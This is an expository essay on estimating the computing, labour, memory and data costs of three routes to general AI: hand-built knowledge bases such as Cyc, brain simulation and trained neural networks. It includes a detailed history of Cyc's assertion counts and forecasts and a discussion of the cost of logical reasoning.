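# Estimating the computing cost of different routes to general AI, from hand-entered knowledge to brain simulation, and choosing between them

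## The approaches and the kinds of cost to compare

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, means a machine that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people do, rather than one narrow job such as playing chess. Researchers have tried to build it in different ways. Some write down what people know in a language that a program can reason over. Others try to copy the workings of the brain into software. The builders of today's leading systems train artificial neural networks on data.

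These approaches differ greatly in the computers, staff and laboratories they need, and those needs are hard to estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, collected published estimates of the computer speed needed to match a human brain. The estimates run from about 10¹² (a trillion) to 10²⁸ operations per second, a spread of sixteen factors of ten. A rough estimate can still be useful, because anyone with a limited budget has to choose what to try first.

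### Three routes in miniature

A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules in a formal language, each called an assertion. For example, it might contain the facts that Maria is a person and that Maria is a parent of Lucia. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives a sample commonsense rule that, for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. In one reasoning step, a program matches x to Maria and y to Lucia, finds both conditions met, and adds a new statement, "Maria loves Lucia", which nobody typed in. A harder question from the paper, whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, takes six commonsense rules and about eight reasoning steps to answer. The rules hold only by default (some parents do not love their children), so the program produces a strong argument rather than a proof. Cyc, which Lenat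 began in the 1980s, is the best-known attempt to do this for common sense as a whole.

A brain simulation computes the activity of model neurons and the synapses that join them over time. The simplest model in common use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, tracks only the neuron's voltage. Suppose the voltage starts at 0, loses a tenth of its value every millisecond, and gains 0.4 every millisecond from other neurons. It reaches 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.084. If the threshold is 1, the neuron now fires, passes a signal to the neurons it connects to, and returns to 0. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that simulating such a neuron takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. A model that also tracks the ion channels in the cell membrane needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Whole brain emulation, the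 most demanding kind of brain simulation, reproduces the causal dynamics of one particular brain at a chosen level of detail.

A trained network starts with arbitrary numbers, called weights, and adjusts them until its predictions improve. A network with one weight might predict an output by multiplying the input by that weight. If the weight starts at 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the prediction is 2, which is 4 too low. The training program then raises the weight, say by a tenth of the error times the input. The weight becomes 1.8 and the error shrinks to 2.4. Another round brings the weight to 2.28 and the error to 1.44, and further rounds bring the weight closer to 3. A large language model learns to predict text in much the same way, with billions of weights or more.

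Brain simulations and trained networks both consist of many simple connected units, and people call both of them "neural". The difference is that the numbers in a brain simulation should come from measurements of a brain, while those in a trained network come from the adjustment process.

### Units, and a scale for them

A FLOP, the unit of computing work, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 0.9 × 0.76. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse because people write "FLOPS" for both.

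Running compute is the speed, in FLOP/s, needed to operate a finished system, usually at human pace. Training compute is the total FLOP used to make a network learn before anyone uses it. Because one is a speed and the other is a total, comparing them requires a running time. For example, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses as much computation as a simulation that runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a little under four months.

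| Machine | Speed in FLOP/s | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary laptop | about 10¹² | rough peak, including the graphics processor |
| One Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work | 2 × 10¹⁵ | peak, with 8-bit numbers |
| LineShine, in Shenzhen | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | measured on a standard test |
| Colossus 2, in Memphis | 2.9 × 10²¹ | estimated peak, with 8-bit numbers |

Each row is one or two thousand times faster than the row above. LineShine leads the November 2026 list of TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers. Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI, is the largest AI data centre by computing capacity according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI counts it as equal to 1.475 million H100 chips and rates each H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. The figure in the table is the product of these two numbers.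 A laptop would need about ninety years to match one second of Colossus 2 running at its peak.

These figures are less exact than they look. LineShine scores 2.2 × 10¹⁸ on the standard test, but TOP500 also reports 7.9 × 10¹⁸, 3.6 times as much, on a test that allows less precise numbers. Peak figures also assume that the chips never have to wait. The owner of the largest data centre may divide it among many jobs rather than use it as one machine. The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate any figure for the biggest computer is too low by a factor of about three after a year.

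### Five costs to keep apart

A useful estimate separates five costs: the compute to run the system, the compute to build it, memory, human labour, and data or measurement. Memory here means the amount of data, in bytes, that the system must hold ready while it works.

| Cost | Hand-entered knowledge base | Brain simulation | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running compute | Reasoning steps for each answer | Updates to every neuron and synapse, typically a thousand or more per simulated second | Passing each input through the weights |
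| Compute to build | Small | Turning scans into a wiring diagram; fitting the model neurons to recordings | Training compute, often the largest item |
| Memory | The assertions, and indexes for finding them | The current state of every neuron and synapse | The weights |
| Human labour | Writing and checking assertions, the largest item | Checking the traced wiring; neuroscience research | Research, engineering, preparation of data |
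| Data or measurement | Mostly what the staff already know | Scans and recordings of brains | Huge collections of text, images or other examples |

Memory has its own row because it has grown far more slowly than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024 that is about 42,400 times as fast but has only about 540 times as much memory. They estimate that a single modern chip is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain with simple model neurons. But the simulation needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and each chip holds 0.288, so storing it takes four to seven chips.

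Some cells of the table have no reliable number. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate only the computing cost of running a brain simulation. They leave out fitting the model to data because, they say, the cost varies too much from case to case and there are no standard figures for it. Their estimates are therefore a lower bound on the computing cost of the whole project, and the total could be much higher.

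Measurement can also be the main obstacle, and it is just as easy to overlook. In *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Rathi (2022) used the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would match the functions of the brain, and noted that the fastest supercomputer of 2021 already exceeded it. By that estimate, there was already enough computing power to run a brain emulation. Rathi still didn't expect one until the 2030s or 2040s, because nobody could scan a brain in enough detail. The date is a guess that depends on tiny scanning robots that did not exist, but the scanning problem was real. Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes), according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

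The easiest mistake is to compare what one route needs to run with what another needs to be built. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc can answer commonsense questions almost instantly on a typical laptop. Comparing that laptop with a data centre like Colossus 2, in which a company trains a language model, makes hand entry appear to need about three billion times less computing power, but only because it sets running Cyc against building the language model. Building Cyc took 2,000 person-years of work (one person-year is what one full-time employee does in a year), which no count of FLOP includes. The language model needs only a small fraction of the data centre to answer one question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that these sites house the chips that both train models and operate them, which makes it even easier to confuse the two requirements.

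The three billion figure disappears when we compare one approach's running cost with the other's. Comparing their building costs means comparing salaries with mostly chips and electricity, so we need a price for each.

### Moravec's trade-off

Hans Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) explains why the routes need such different amounts of computing, and most later comparisons rely on that explanation. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had estimated that about 100 trillion calculations per second would match the brain, assuming that a program replaces each group of a few hundred neurons with an efficient routine that does the same job. He then asked what happens if the level of detail changes, meaning the size of the smallest part that the program represents.

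Modeling the brain at a finer level, such as every single neuron, takes more computing, perhaps much more, but requires less insight from the builders. If they have good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, they can copy the brain without having to discover what a few hundred neurons accomplish together or invent an efficient way to do it. At a coarser level, the builders may use any method that achieves the same mental function. This can reduce the computing needed, but someone has to devise the method.

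Programs that reproduce the brain's abilities neuron by neuron are a subset of all programs with those abilities. The most efficient program in the full set therefore needs at most as much computation to run as the most efficient one in the subset. This doesn't establish how large the difference is, or how long people would have to search for the most efficient program overall.

Moravec wrote that a highly abstract program with humanlike intelligence might run on the personal computers of 2000, but would take world-class geniuses several lifetimes to devise. Alternatively, even the most efficient program might need many times the power of those computers, and finding it might be beyond human ability. "We don't know," he wrote. Estimates of the computing power needed to run the most abstract form of general AI still have this uncertainty.

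Sandberg and Bostrom expanded the same idea into eleven levels of detail, from "classic AI", the most abstract, to quantum interactions between molecules. Their estimates of running compute range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for single molecules, with question marks for the two most abstract levels. They add that fine levels need enormous amounts of simple information, such as the positions of molecules, while coarse levels need a small amount of very complex information. They also note that copying a brain still requires some understanding of how it functions, if only to know which measurements matter.

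Trained networks don't fit neatly on this ladder, because their designers copy little of the brain and need no full theory of the mind. Instead, an automatic search over the weights finds the program, using training data and large amounts of compute that in effect replace insight. Moravec expected something similar. He thought the most promising route was robots whose perception programs would improve step by step, with trial and error wherever insight failed, rather than hand-written reasoning or neural simulation. He was roughly right about the mechanism but wrong that robotics would lead the way, since the leading systems of 2026 owe more to text than to robots.

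### What counts as success

Dividing one project's cost by another's is meaningless if the projects achieved different things, as projects on different routes often do. A knowledge base is considered to work when it answers commonsense questions, a brain simulation when its activity resembles that of a living brain, and a trained network when it scores well on a benchmark.

Existing definitions of general AI are little help in comparing costs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls the term "frustratingly nebulous" and proposes defining it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not really general, so defining general AI by human ability is contradictory. It also argues that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. The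 second objection matters more for comparing costs, because a somewhat arbitrary target can still make costs comparable if the same test is used for every route.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes the most usable test so far. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation of speech and action, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. A system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same unpublished tasks. A system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is a reasonable target for general AI. The test measures only what a system can do, so it can be used on a knowledge base, a simulated brain or a trained network.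 It is still incomplete, because good tasks are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

The choice of test can affect which approach looks better. Lenat and Marcus list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, beginning with the ability to explain every answer down to the source of each fact. A knowledge base can do that with little extra work, while they judged the language models of 2023 to be weak at most of the list. The knowledge base loses this advantage under the DeepMind test. Moravec pointed out that Cyc, even if it succeeded, would lack visual, auditory and tactile understanding, so it would fail on perception alone. Cyc's cost therefore covers only one part of a general AI, and a fair comparison has to add the cost of the rest.

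Brain simulation has the opposite problem, because its advocates often want more than general AI. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between emulations that show basic brain activity, such as sleep or waking, emulations with the full human range of behaviour and learning, and emulations that reproduce a particular individual. Only the second goal corresponds to general AI. The first falls short of it, and the third requires memories and skills that are not needed to pass the DeepMind test. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up. That would be a failure for someone who wants the writer back, but it hardly matters to someone who wants general AI, who would waste money by paying for a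 scan of the writer's brain.

The target should also include speed. Burnell and colleagues measure it separately, noting that a system that fixes a programming bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. For a brain simulation, the usual measure is the slowdown factor, which is the number of seconds of computer time needed to simulate one second of brain time. A simulation that needs an hour for each second has a slowdown factor of 3,600. It would need at least 3,600 times its current computing speed to think at human pace, so a cost quoted for the slow version has to be scaled up before it can be used to estimate the cost of general AI.

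## Counting the facts, labour and storage of a hand-entered knowledge base

Most of the cost of a hand-entered knowledge base is wages, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate. The labour in person-years is the number of assertions the finished system will need, multiplied by the hours each one takes, including discussion beforehand and testing afterwards, and divided by the hours in a working year. Multiplying that by the yearly cost of an employee gives the cost of the labour. The storage needed is the number of assertions multiplied by the bytes each one occupies.

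Cyc is the obvious source of realistic values. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, which collects the figures its makers released over forty years, puts labour at a constant $100,000 per person-year. It also gives the project's own estimate that one rule took about 80 minutes, including questioning an expert and debugging. At that rate, someone who works 2,000 hours a year can write 1,500 rules. The table applies these values to four totals that Lenat or others gave for Cyc at different times.

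| Assertions | Labour at 80 minutes each | Cost | Storage at 1,000 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 170 person-years | $17 million | 0.25 gigabytes |
| 1 million | 670 person-years | $67 million | 1 gigabyte |
| 30 million | 20,000 person-years | $2 billion | 30 gigabytes |
| 100 million | 67,000 person-years | $6.7 billion | 100 gigabytes |

A thousand bytes per assertion is generous. "Maria is a parent of Lucia" contains three terms, and a program can store each as a four-byte number. The remaining space can hold an English wording, a note of who entered the assertion, and indexes for finding it. Even so, the knowledge base in the last row fits on a phone, and the one in the first row would have fitted on one large disk drive of the mid-1980s, so storage never held Cyc back. The labour estimate is far less certain, because it depends on the total number of assertions and the time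 per assertion, neither of which anybody knew well.

### Why Lenat started by typing

Lenat had first tried to make programs that discover things for themselves. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for deciding what to explore. It rediscovered the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), then drifted into trivial arithmetic. Lenat could get it making discoveries again by adding rules, but never for long. Its successor, EURISKO, could invent its own rules, but it also stopped making discoveries.

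In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the software designer Stephen Wolfram (2023) recalls fearing that the Automated Mathematician did much less than its description promised. Years later he thought it had a valid problem behind it. A program can easily generate endless true theorems from a set of axioms, but identifying the ones human mathematicians would find interesting is much harder.

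Lenat concluded that people don't run out of ideas because they know so much else to draw on. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argued that we mostly learn a new thing by finding something similar that we already know and noting the differences. Suppose a knowledge base represents medicine as a kind of warfare, with bacteria as the enemy soldiers. If it has a rule about infiltrators who undermine an enemy from within but no medical counterpart, the program can propose one and make most of the substitutions itself. Close matches are rare when there are only a few hundred entries, but in a large knowledge base, adding a fact might take little more than pointing to similar facts already there.

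Reading posed the same problem. In a sentence about police arresting demonstrators "because they feared violence", "they" means the police. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. A program needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell the difference, yet it was supposed to acquire such knowledge by reading. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) compared the solution to priming a pump. People would write a million axioms by hand, and from the mid-1990s the program would use them to learn the rest from text. He wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had started in 1984 knowing that they had little chance of success but seeing no alternative.

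Lenat's argument was reasonable in 1984, but interpreting sentences like the one about the demonstrators has turned out not to require a million hand-entered axioms. He maintained that word statistics could not settle such sentences, but large language models now do so routinely after training on text. Lenat came close to accepting this himself. In their 2023 paper, he and Marcus judged that chatbots were often better than Cyc at understanding English, and hoped that chatbots could translate text into Cyc's formal language.

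### The forecasts of the 1980s

Lenat and colleagues based their schedule on a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. They assumed that one person could encode a paragraph a day and put the total at about 150 person-years, which implies 200 working days a year. They noted that the *Encyclopædia Britannica* had nine times as many articles, each about five times as long. Encoding it at the same pace would have taken 6,750 person-years.

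Lenat and colleagues used the encyclopedia partly to find out what its readers already knew. Each article presupposes common sense, so encoding an article meant encoding that as well. In autumn 1985 an average article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team guessed that this would fall to about one new entry per ten articles once they had encoded a few thousand. The whole forecast depends on this guess. If 25,000 articles remain, a rate of 0.1 entries per article adds 2,500 common-sense entries, while a rate of 30 adds 750,000. The team said beforehand that if the rate didn't fall, they might need a new way of organising the knowledge to keep it from exploding in size.

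The rule count usually quoted from those years is 250,000, but accounts disagree about the estimated labour. The University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2024), a set of lecture slides, gives 350 person-years. Another account dates the estimate to 1986 and gives at least 1,000 person-years, probably twice that. The lower figure works out to 2.8 hours per rule and the higher one to at least eight. At a 1983 meeting at Stanford, Lenat, Alan Kay, Marvin Minsky and others had estimated 1,000 to 3,000 person-years.

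Cyc went on to use about 2,000 person-years of labour, so the Stanford range looks very good as a labour forecast. But that work produced about 120 times as many assertions as the 250,000 rules, and Cyc still didn't learn by reading.

### What the record shows, and why the averages mislead

| Year | Assertions | Person-years | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 | not given | Lenat |
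| 2001–2002 | 1.5 million | not given | $60 million | Liu |
| 2017 | 21 million | 1,000 | $120 million | University of Mannheim |
| 2022 | 30 million | 2,000 | $200 million | Liu |

The last row works out to about $7 per assertion and 15,000 assertions per person-year, or one every eight minutes. Using these numbers to price the next knowledge base would probably give a badly wrong answer.

Eight minutes is a tenth of the 80 minutes that the project allowed for a rule. At 80 minutes each, 30 million assertions would have taken 20,000 person-years, ten times what Cyc used, so the staff can't have produced most of them that carefully. Liu describes a faster method, used for a terrorism database that Cycorp, Lenat's company, built in the 2000s. Intelligence specialists with little training filled in forms, and each could enter up to 100 assertions an hour. At that speed, one person could enter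 all of the database's 200,000 assertions in a year. A typical assertion gives the year a group was founded. A commonsense rule, by the 80-minute estimate, took more than 130 times as long, so an average over both kinds doesn't predict how long either kind takes.

The average cost per assertion also depends on when it is measured. By around 2002, Cyc had cost about $40 per assertion, and at that rate 30 million assertions would have cost $1.2 billion. The assertions added over the next twenty years cost about $5 each, perhaps because the tools improved or because more of the new entries were simple facts for paying customers. Liu does not strongly favour either explanation, and compares the drop to the fall in costs that most industries see with experience.

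Even the counts are unreliable. An introduction to Cyc that circulated online in the mid-1990s gave a count of about 400,000 "significant" assertions, when Lenat was reporting a million. For 2017, published totals range from 21 to 24.5 million, and estimates of the labour are either about 1,000 or about 2,000 person-years. The counts are uncertain partly because it is hard to decide what to include. By 1995 Cyc had inferred and stored millions of conclusions from its axioms, and including them would multiply the total, although nobody entered them by hand.

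Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. It had one general assertion that two occupations are unrelated unless one is a special case of the other, and about a thousand more such as "surgeons are doctors". The staff could instead have entered a million assertions like "surgeons are rarely masons", which would have lowered the cost per assertion without adding any knowledge.

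### How much a person knows

An estimator who can't trust the builders' count can try to measure how much people remember instead. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, did this in 1986 by treating memory as a channel that carries information from the past to the future. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer used experiments in which people had read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music, then answered true-or-false or multiple-choice questions minutes to days later. Such questions can detect even a vague memory. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material removed the effect of good guessing. Landauer converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

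An invented example shows how to convert a memory-test score into bits. Suppose someone sees 1,000 pictures and stores each as a random string of *k* bits. A new picture will seem familiar if its string matches a stored one, and the chance of that is roughly 1,000 divided by 2ᵏ. If the person mistakes one new picture in ten for an old one, 2ᵏ must be about 10,000, so *k* is a little over 13. At six or seven seconds per picture, the person has stored about two bits per second.

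Landauer found that people remember two bits per second from nearly all the kinds of material. Over a lifetime of waking hours, that is somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that his other methods, including one based on how many words students know, gave the same order of magnitude. It also cites a detailed published critique, which Landauer answered. His rate is at least compatible with how fast people act on information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) cites a survey that puts that speed at about 10 bits per second across tasks as different as typing and perception. However, this figure describes how fast people choose among actions and doesn't measure memory.

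Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that language alone takes 12.5 million bits, with bounds of about 0.8 and 41 million. Nearly all of that is for word meanings, at 300 bits for each of 40,000 words. Grammar takes only about 700 bits. If both estimates are roughly right, knowledge of how a language works is about one percent of what a person remembers.

A billion bits is about 6 to 20 million assertions. Picking one term out of 100,000, the size of Cyc's vocabulary in 1995, takes 17 bits, so a fact with three terms takes about 50 bits and a rule with ten terms about 170. Cyc has 30 million assertions, so by this measure it passed the human total years ago, which should make us suspicious of the measure. Much of what Landauer's subjects remembered was pictures and tunes, which Cyc doesn't store, and he didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle. More importantly, he measured what his subjects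 had added to brains that could already see, hear and generalise, and Cyc had no such abilities to build on.

Minsky made a simpler guess of 800,000 concepts, assuming 200,000 waking hours between birth and the age of 21 and four new concepts an hour. Twenty-one years contain only about 184,000 hours, of which about 120,000 are waking, so his rate would give roughly half a million concepts. Kay reached 900,000 by assuming 30 concepts for each of the 30,000 encyclopedia articles. Lenat's group settled on a million. By 2017 Cyc had about 1.5 million terms, although about a million of them stood for particular well-known entities, such as Barack Obama or the United States. It had reached the target but still lacked the ability that a million concepts were expected to produce.

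### Why the finish line kept moving

The total that Lenat thought necessary generally rose, though not steadily. In the mid-1980s it was 250,000 rules. A 1989 claim that a million assertions amounted to 0.1 percent of common sense implied a billion in all, and the team thought Cyc needed 10 to 50 percent of them before it could learn alone. That threshold was about 10 million facts in 1991, but fell to a million in 1995, which Cyc already had. In 2001 Lenat expected Cyc to have 100 million by 2007, enough to match a typical person. In 2015, with 15 million assertions entered, he described the pump as 95 percent primed.

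One cause was that common sense consists largely of things nobody thinks to mention. According to Liu's history, the staff once entered the rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, and Cyc inferred that a melted bronze statue is still a statue. People who write such a rule don't notice a missing exception until the program makes a mistake, so they can't count the exceptions in advance. Kay's figure of 30 concepts per article is close to the "dozens" that Lenat and colleagues reported in 1985, a rate they expected to fall.

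The staff also moved from encoding the content of encyclopedia articles to encoding the unwritten knowledge that the articles' writers assumed readers had. Around 1990 they rewrote the knowledge base in a more expressive logic, because the old language could not easily handle a sentence such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", which describes one country's belief about what another wanted. The rewrite was probably the right decision, but it meant entering much of the material again.

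The most serious problem was that Cyc was to be judged to have enough knowledge when it began to learn on its own, so whenever it failed to do so, its builders could conclude that it needed more. A better procedure would have been to fix a set of commonsense questions at the start and plot the share answered correctly against the number of assertions. If the curve rises steadily, it gives a basis for estimating the total needed. If it flattens early, adding more assertions won't help. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Without one, the required total was still a guess, as it had been in 1985.

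### What the effort showed

Marcus is among Cyc's more sympathetic judges, so that complaint carries extra weight. In a 2023 paper, he and Lenat defend Cyc's kind of step-by-step reasoning from stated premises and propose combining it with language models. The economist Robin Hanson saw no obvious serious mistake in the project's choices and called the size, scope and integration of the result "truly spectacular".

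The best evidence for reuse comes from a medical application. To answer questions about heart surgery for the Cleveland Clinic, the staff added 120,000 assertions, about 0.5 percent of the knowledge base. Lenat said in 2019 that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used in its answers had been there before the project began. If that's right, Cyc's general knowledge helped it answer specialized questions. But the figure comes from Cyc's developer, and it doesn't show that a program written only for heart surgery would have done worse.

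Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, called Cyc the most notorious failure in the history of AI, and Davis reported in 2016 that milder versions of this opinion were common even among specialists in formal knowledge. Liu found no commercial use of Cyc that was fundamentally different from the data-integration systems and expert systems (programs built on specialists' rules) that ordinary software companies sell.

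Cyc delivered a large, usable knowledge base for about the labour predicted in 1983, but the predicted learning never followed. Nobody measured its progress along the way, so we don't know whether it needed more assertions or something that assertions can't supply. Cyc's 30 million assertions are therefore at best a lower bound on what Lenat's plan required.

### When machines write the formal statements

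The figure of 80 minutes per rule is for a person's time, but people no longer have to write the rules themselves. Language models can now write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step.

If a model wrote 100 million commonsense assertions of 100 tokens (word fragments) each, at $10 per million tokens, the total would be $100,000. Writing them by hand would cost $6.7 billion at 80 minutes each.

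Writing the assertions is only part of the labour, because people also have to check them. Lean can check a mathematical proof because the axioms and rules of logic determine whether each step is valid. People still have to confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the English one, but they needn't read the whole proof. No such checker exists for "parents love their children". A program can confirm that the sentence is well formed and look for contradictions with other assertions, but it can't derive from axioms whether the sentence is generally true or in which circumstances it fails.

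Lenat and Marcus described Cyc's staff checking by hand whether each axiom was true by default, whether it was general enough, and which context it belonged in. In 2006 Cycorp tried a system that automatically turned English into formal sentences, and human reviewers judged about half of its output correct. Today's models should do far better, but people would still have to check their output. At one minute per assertion, checking 100 million would take about 830 person-years and cost $83 million, over 800 times the assumed cost of writing them.

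Checking only a sample would take much less labour, but it would leave errors in the rest. Answering the previous section's question, whether a person watching their daughter's first step is smiling, takes six commonsense rules. If 2 percent of the assertions are false and errors are independent, about one in nine arguments of that length will rest on at least one false rule, and the share rises with the number of rules.

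A second model could do the checking, which may be good enough for many purposes. But a model that can reliably judge 100 million commonsense assertions already has most of the common sense that Lenat wanted to type in. The knowledge base would then be useful mainly for making answers traceable, which doesn't require writing 100 million assertions in advance. A model could write the six rules when someone asks the question, and a person who cares about the answer could check them in six minutes.

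## Estimating the computing needed to reason over a large knowledge base

A knowledge base of 100 million assertions fits on a phone, but answering a question from it can take an unlimited amount of computing. A program usually has to combine several assertions to reach the answer, and it has to search for a combination that works because the right one isn't known in advance.

### How the cost of a search grows

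A blind search, in which the program tries every possibility in turn, takes about *b* to the power *d* reasoning steps. The branching factor, *b*, is the number of steps the program could take at each point, and the depth, *d*, is the number of steps in the shortest argument that answers the question. If *b* is 10, for example, there are 10 possible first steps, 100 sequences of two steps and 1,000 sequences of three. The table shows how long the search takes at a million steps per second.

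| Depth | Time if b = 10 | Time if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 seconds | 0.00003 seconds |
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 0.001 seconds |
| 15 | 32 years | 0.03 seconds |
| 20 | 3.2 million years | 1 second |

At *b* = 10, a computer a thousand times as fast searches only three levels deeper in the same time. Reducing *b* from 10 to 2 shortens a search to depth 20 from three million years to a second. Work on a faster reasoning program should therefore start with ruling out useless steps.

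A large knowledge base allows far more than ten possible steps. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc could generate tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step from its tens of millions of assertions, or roughly a thousand per assertion. A few more steps would bring the total to trillions of trillions. Storing 10²⁴ conclusions at one byte each would take about 400 times as much space as images of a whole human brain at 10-nanometre resolution. Cyc therefore derives most conclusions only when someone asks a question.

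Knowing both ends of an argument makes the search much shorter. In a genetics project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistics linked certain mutations to certain diseases, and Cyc looked for a chain of about ten biological steps that could explain each link. According to Lenat and Marcus, this was exponentially faster than asking Cyc to propose plausible chains without a target. That is believable if the program can search from both ends and meet in the middle. A ten-step chain with *b* = 10 then requires two searches of depth five, which together take about 200,000 steps, compared with 10 billion for a single search of depth ten.

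### What logic can guarantee

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, spent much of his career trying to give programs common sense through logic. His *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) explains theoretical limits on that approach. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed that for some kinds of problem, no procedure is guaranteed to solve every case. One such problem is deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some", is a theorem. If the sentence follows from the axioms, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't, the search may run forever without establishing that no proof exists.

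The other limit concerns problems that a program can always solve, but perhaps not in a reasonable time. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". A program can check whether a set of such sentences can all be true together by trying every combination of true and false for the basic statements. With 50 basic statements there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, and checking them at a million per second takes about 36 years. Each further statement doubles the time. No known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst cases. Stephen Cook and Richard Karp developed the theory of such problems.

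In the 1980s, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman described a trade-off between how much a language can express and how quickly a program can reason in it. In one small language for describing categories, a program can quickly check whether one description covers another. Adding only the ability to narrow a relation, for example from "child" to "child who is a doctor", makes the worst cases intractable.

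| Language | A sentence it can express | Cost of answering any question in it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph: labelled links between pairs of things | Fred's wife is Wilma | Low, because the program only follows links |
| Propositional logic | If it rains and the roof leaks, the floor gets wet | Always finite, but can double with each added statement |
| First-order logic | Every Swede has a mother | The search may never end |
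| Higher-order logic, with beliefs | Juliet expected Romeo to know that she was alive | No procedure finds every valid conclusion, even with unlimited time |

Most developers choose a restricted language because it is faster. Lenat and Marcus object that this leaves out too much of what people say. "Every Swede has a king" has the same grammar as "Every Swede has a mother", but only the king is the same person for every Swede. First-order logic expresses the difference by changing the order of "every" and "some", which a plain knowledge graph can't do. Even first-order logic is awkward for sentences about beliefs, so around 1990 Cyc's staff adopted CycL, a more expressive language based on higher-order logic.

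These limits all describe worst cases. McCarthy points out that people often solve such problems much faster than the general procedures would, though not reliably. Their success seems to depend on features of the problems that nobody has precisely identified. We therefore can't use the theory to estimate how much computing a typical commonsense question needs.

### How Cyc avoids blind search

Cyc's builders first looked for one fast method of reasoning in CycL, their expressive language. Lenat and Marcus call this a trap, because such a method probably doesn't exist. The team got around this by separating Cyc's knowledge from its methods of reasoning. Each assertion has a version in CycL, but Cyc can also store copies in other forms for special-purpose reasoners, which are fast on one kind of problem. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

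One of them answers questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. A general program might have to follow dozens of links, from Austin to Texas to the United States and so on. The special reasoner works out all such chains ahead of time and stores the results, so it needs only one lookup. This saves computing but uses more memory. If each of a million places lies inside 30 larger ones, the program stores 30 million pairs. Other reasoners are much narrower, such as one that applies the quadratic formula and one that balances chemical equations.

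When someone asks Cyc a question, it first runs the most efficient reasoner that can make progress. All the reasoners then get another chance to contribute, and the process repeats until they find an answer or run out of time. The time limit depends on the application, and Cyc interrupts any reasoner that runs longer than the time it bid.

Cyc used to call a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat recalls that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that this had been happening for decades. The team turned it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. This is good evidence that general search was useless at Cyc's scale.

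Building the special reasoners also takes labour. When Cyc gets the right answers too slowly in a new application, the staff show its chain of reasoning to human experts and ask how they avoid so many steps. The staff often turn the reply into a new reasoner. The number of reasoners grew by about 30 a year between 1989 and 2023. This is a small-scale example of Moravec's trade-off between computing and insight, with the builders supplying the insight for one type of problem at a time.

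Cyc also divides its knowledge into contexts, which its builders call microtheories. In *Douglas Lenat*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat said it took the team about five years to accept that the whole knowledge base could not be consistent. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a single contradiction anywhere could let a program prove anything. Contexts keep conflicting assertions apart, so Cyc can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and report that there are none in the real world.

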